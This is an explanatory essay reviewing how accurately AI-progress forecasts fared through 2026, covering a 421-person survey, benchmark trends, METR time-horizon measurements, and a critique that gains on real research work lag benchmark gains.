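*AI 2027* looked extreme when it appeared in April 2025. Todd cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that events have since moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of the period. It even underestimated revenue, forecasting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

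At 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, an event it places 24 months after publication would arrive after 27 to 34 months, between mid-2027 and early 2028. The writers' own median dates were later than the scenario's, so this delay doesn't mean their forecasts were too early. An average over many events also may not show that the hardest steps are still to come.

### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

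The newsletter AI Digest ran a survey around the start of 2025 in which 421 people forecast the year's progress in AI. They were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed the results.

| Quantity | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
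| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts for test scores were mostly close to the results, and one of the errors was an overestimate. These comparisons can't show whether the forecasters' ranges were well calibrated, because a median is a single value. Forecasters did worse on some questions about AI's effects. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did.

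The revenue forecast was too low because it started from an outdated figure and underestimated growth, and the two errors were similar in size. The survey gave forecasters a figure from August 2024, but by the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the August figure, while actual growth from the year-end figure was almost 4.8-fold. Applying the forecast growth rate to the year-end figure would have given about $22 billion.

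This group forecast FrontierMath results much more accurately than a panel of experts did several months later, partly because it was forecasting only a year ahead. The group was also unusually optimistic, and optimistic forecasts did well in 2025. However, respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. Expecting transformative AI soon does not seem to have helped respondents forecast the next year's test scores.

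### A mathematics problem due in 2054

The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the Millennium Prize Problems. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other long-standing problems.

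A median of 2054 would imply about a 4% chance of success by September 2026 if researchers had thought success equally likely in every year. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee such progress, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd had expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Many forecasters probably assumed the same. The assumption was reasonable, but it was about how one ability leads to another, so forecasters could not have corrected it using trends in test scores.

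### Why the forecasts were too low

AI progress sped up in 2024, and forecasters in early 2025 did not know whether it would stay fast or return to its earlier pace. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the two trends, but progress continued at the faster pace.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes another underestimate, made in early 2026. The best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The forecaster raised this to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend was real. About a month later, METR estimated a new model's horizon at 12 hours. Doubling every four months from five hours would have given 40 hours by the end of 2026.

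A compromise of this kind can be a sensible median, but the range around it has to include both trends. If the old trend gives 18 hours and the new one 40, a forecaster who can't choose between them should expect a result near one or the other, and an interval of 20 to 30 hours would miss both. The range should also extend beyond 40 hours, because a trend that has changed once can change again. Todd admits giving further acceleration too little weight.

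The other common mistake was to treat percentage points as equal steps. Todd points out that going from 2% to 4% on a test is as large an improvement as going from 10% to 20%, since both double the score. Comparing scores by ratio fails near the top of the scale, because no score can exceed 100%. Forecasters can avoid both problems by extrapolating the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers.

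On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 40% at the end of 2025. Another gain of 38 percentage points would give 78% at the end of 2026. An equal gain in log-odds would give 96%, and the actual score was already 94% in September 2026. The log-odds method is less precise than this suggests, because starting from the 24% that OpenAI's o3 scored in December 2024 would have given only 58%.

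### Slower gains on real work

Naam accepts that AI has met or beaten many of these forecasts, but argues that benchmark scores are the wrong thing to forecast. The November 2026 critique is based on data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own researchers' use of AI. At Google, AI is 80% reliable on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. The figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, after Naam allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates of the METR horizon for the same period are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

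Part of the gap comes from how METR measures human time. It pays skilled people who are new to a task to complete it, and someone who already knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. Even after adjusting for the full factor of ten, a three- to fourfold gap would remain. METR's tasks are also self-contained and mostly have answers a computer can check, while real work depends on colleagues, unwritten knowledge and changing goals.

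Naam also claims that the gap is growing, which would matter more for long-run forecasts than its current size. A constant gap would matter little. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the horizon on real work would trail the benchmark horizon by a year and a half.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains figures that allow a rough check. Between March and October, the success rate of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the two rates for each month, gives these horizons:

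| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | Over 18 months |

Naam is therefore right about the 80% horizon, although these 80% figures are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than those used to fit the curve. But the 50% horizon on the same work grew almost as fast as METR's. Agents became much better at long tasks while still failing on many short ones.

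Some of those failures may have little to do with ability. If 15% of requests are impossible to carry out as written, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. METR (2026) describes an extreme case in which faulty tasks keep every model's score at 98%, so that every model has a 99% horizon of zero. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide part of the gain. For a manager deciding what to delegate, however, failures matter whatever their cause, so Naam's figures are the more useful guide.

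Agents' success depends on the kind of work as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models.

### METR's November update

Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026, adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. So the faster trend has continued through most of 2026. In the same year, METR also found that research at Anthropic was speeding up.

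Models did much worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have improved models at mathematics and programming largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Rewarding good answers is harder when people disagree about what a good answer is, or when it takes months to find out. These tests of judgement are new, so there is no trend to extrapolate, and a low score does not mean that progress is slow.

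The choice of measure can change a forecast date by about two years. If the 50% horizon on METR's tasks is 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach one working month around the end of June 2027, well before the running example's range begins. If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks is 2.2 hours and doubles every five months, it will reach one working month in May 2029.
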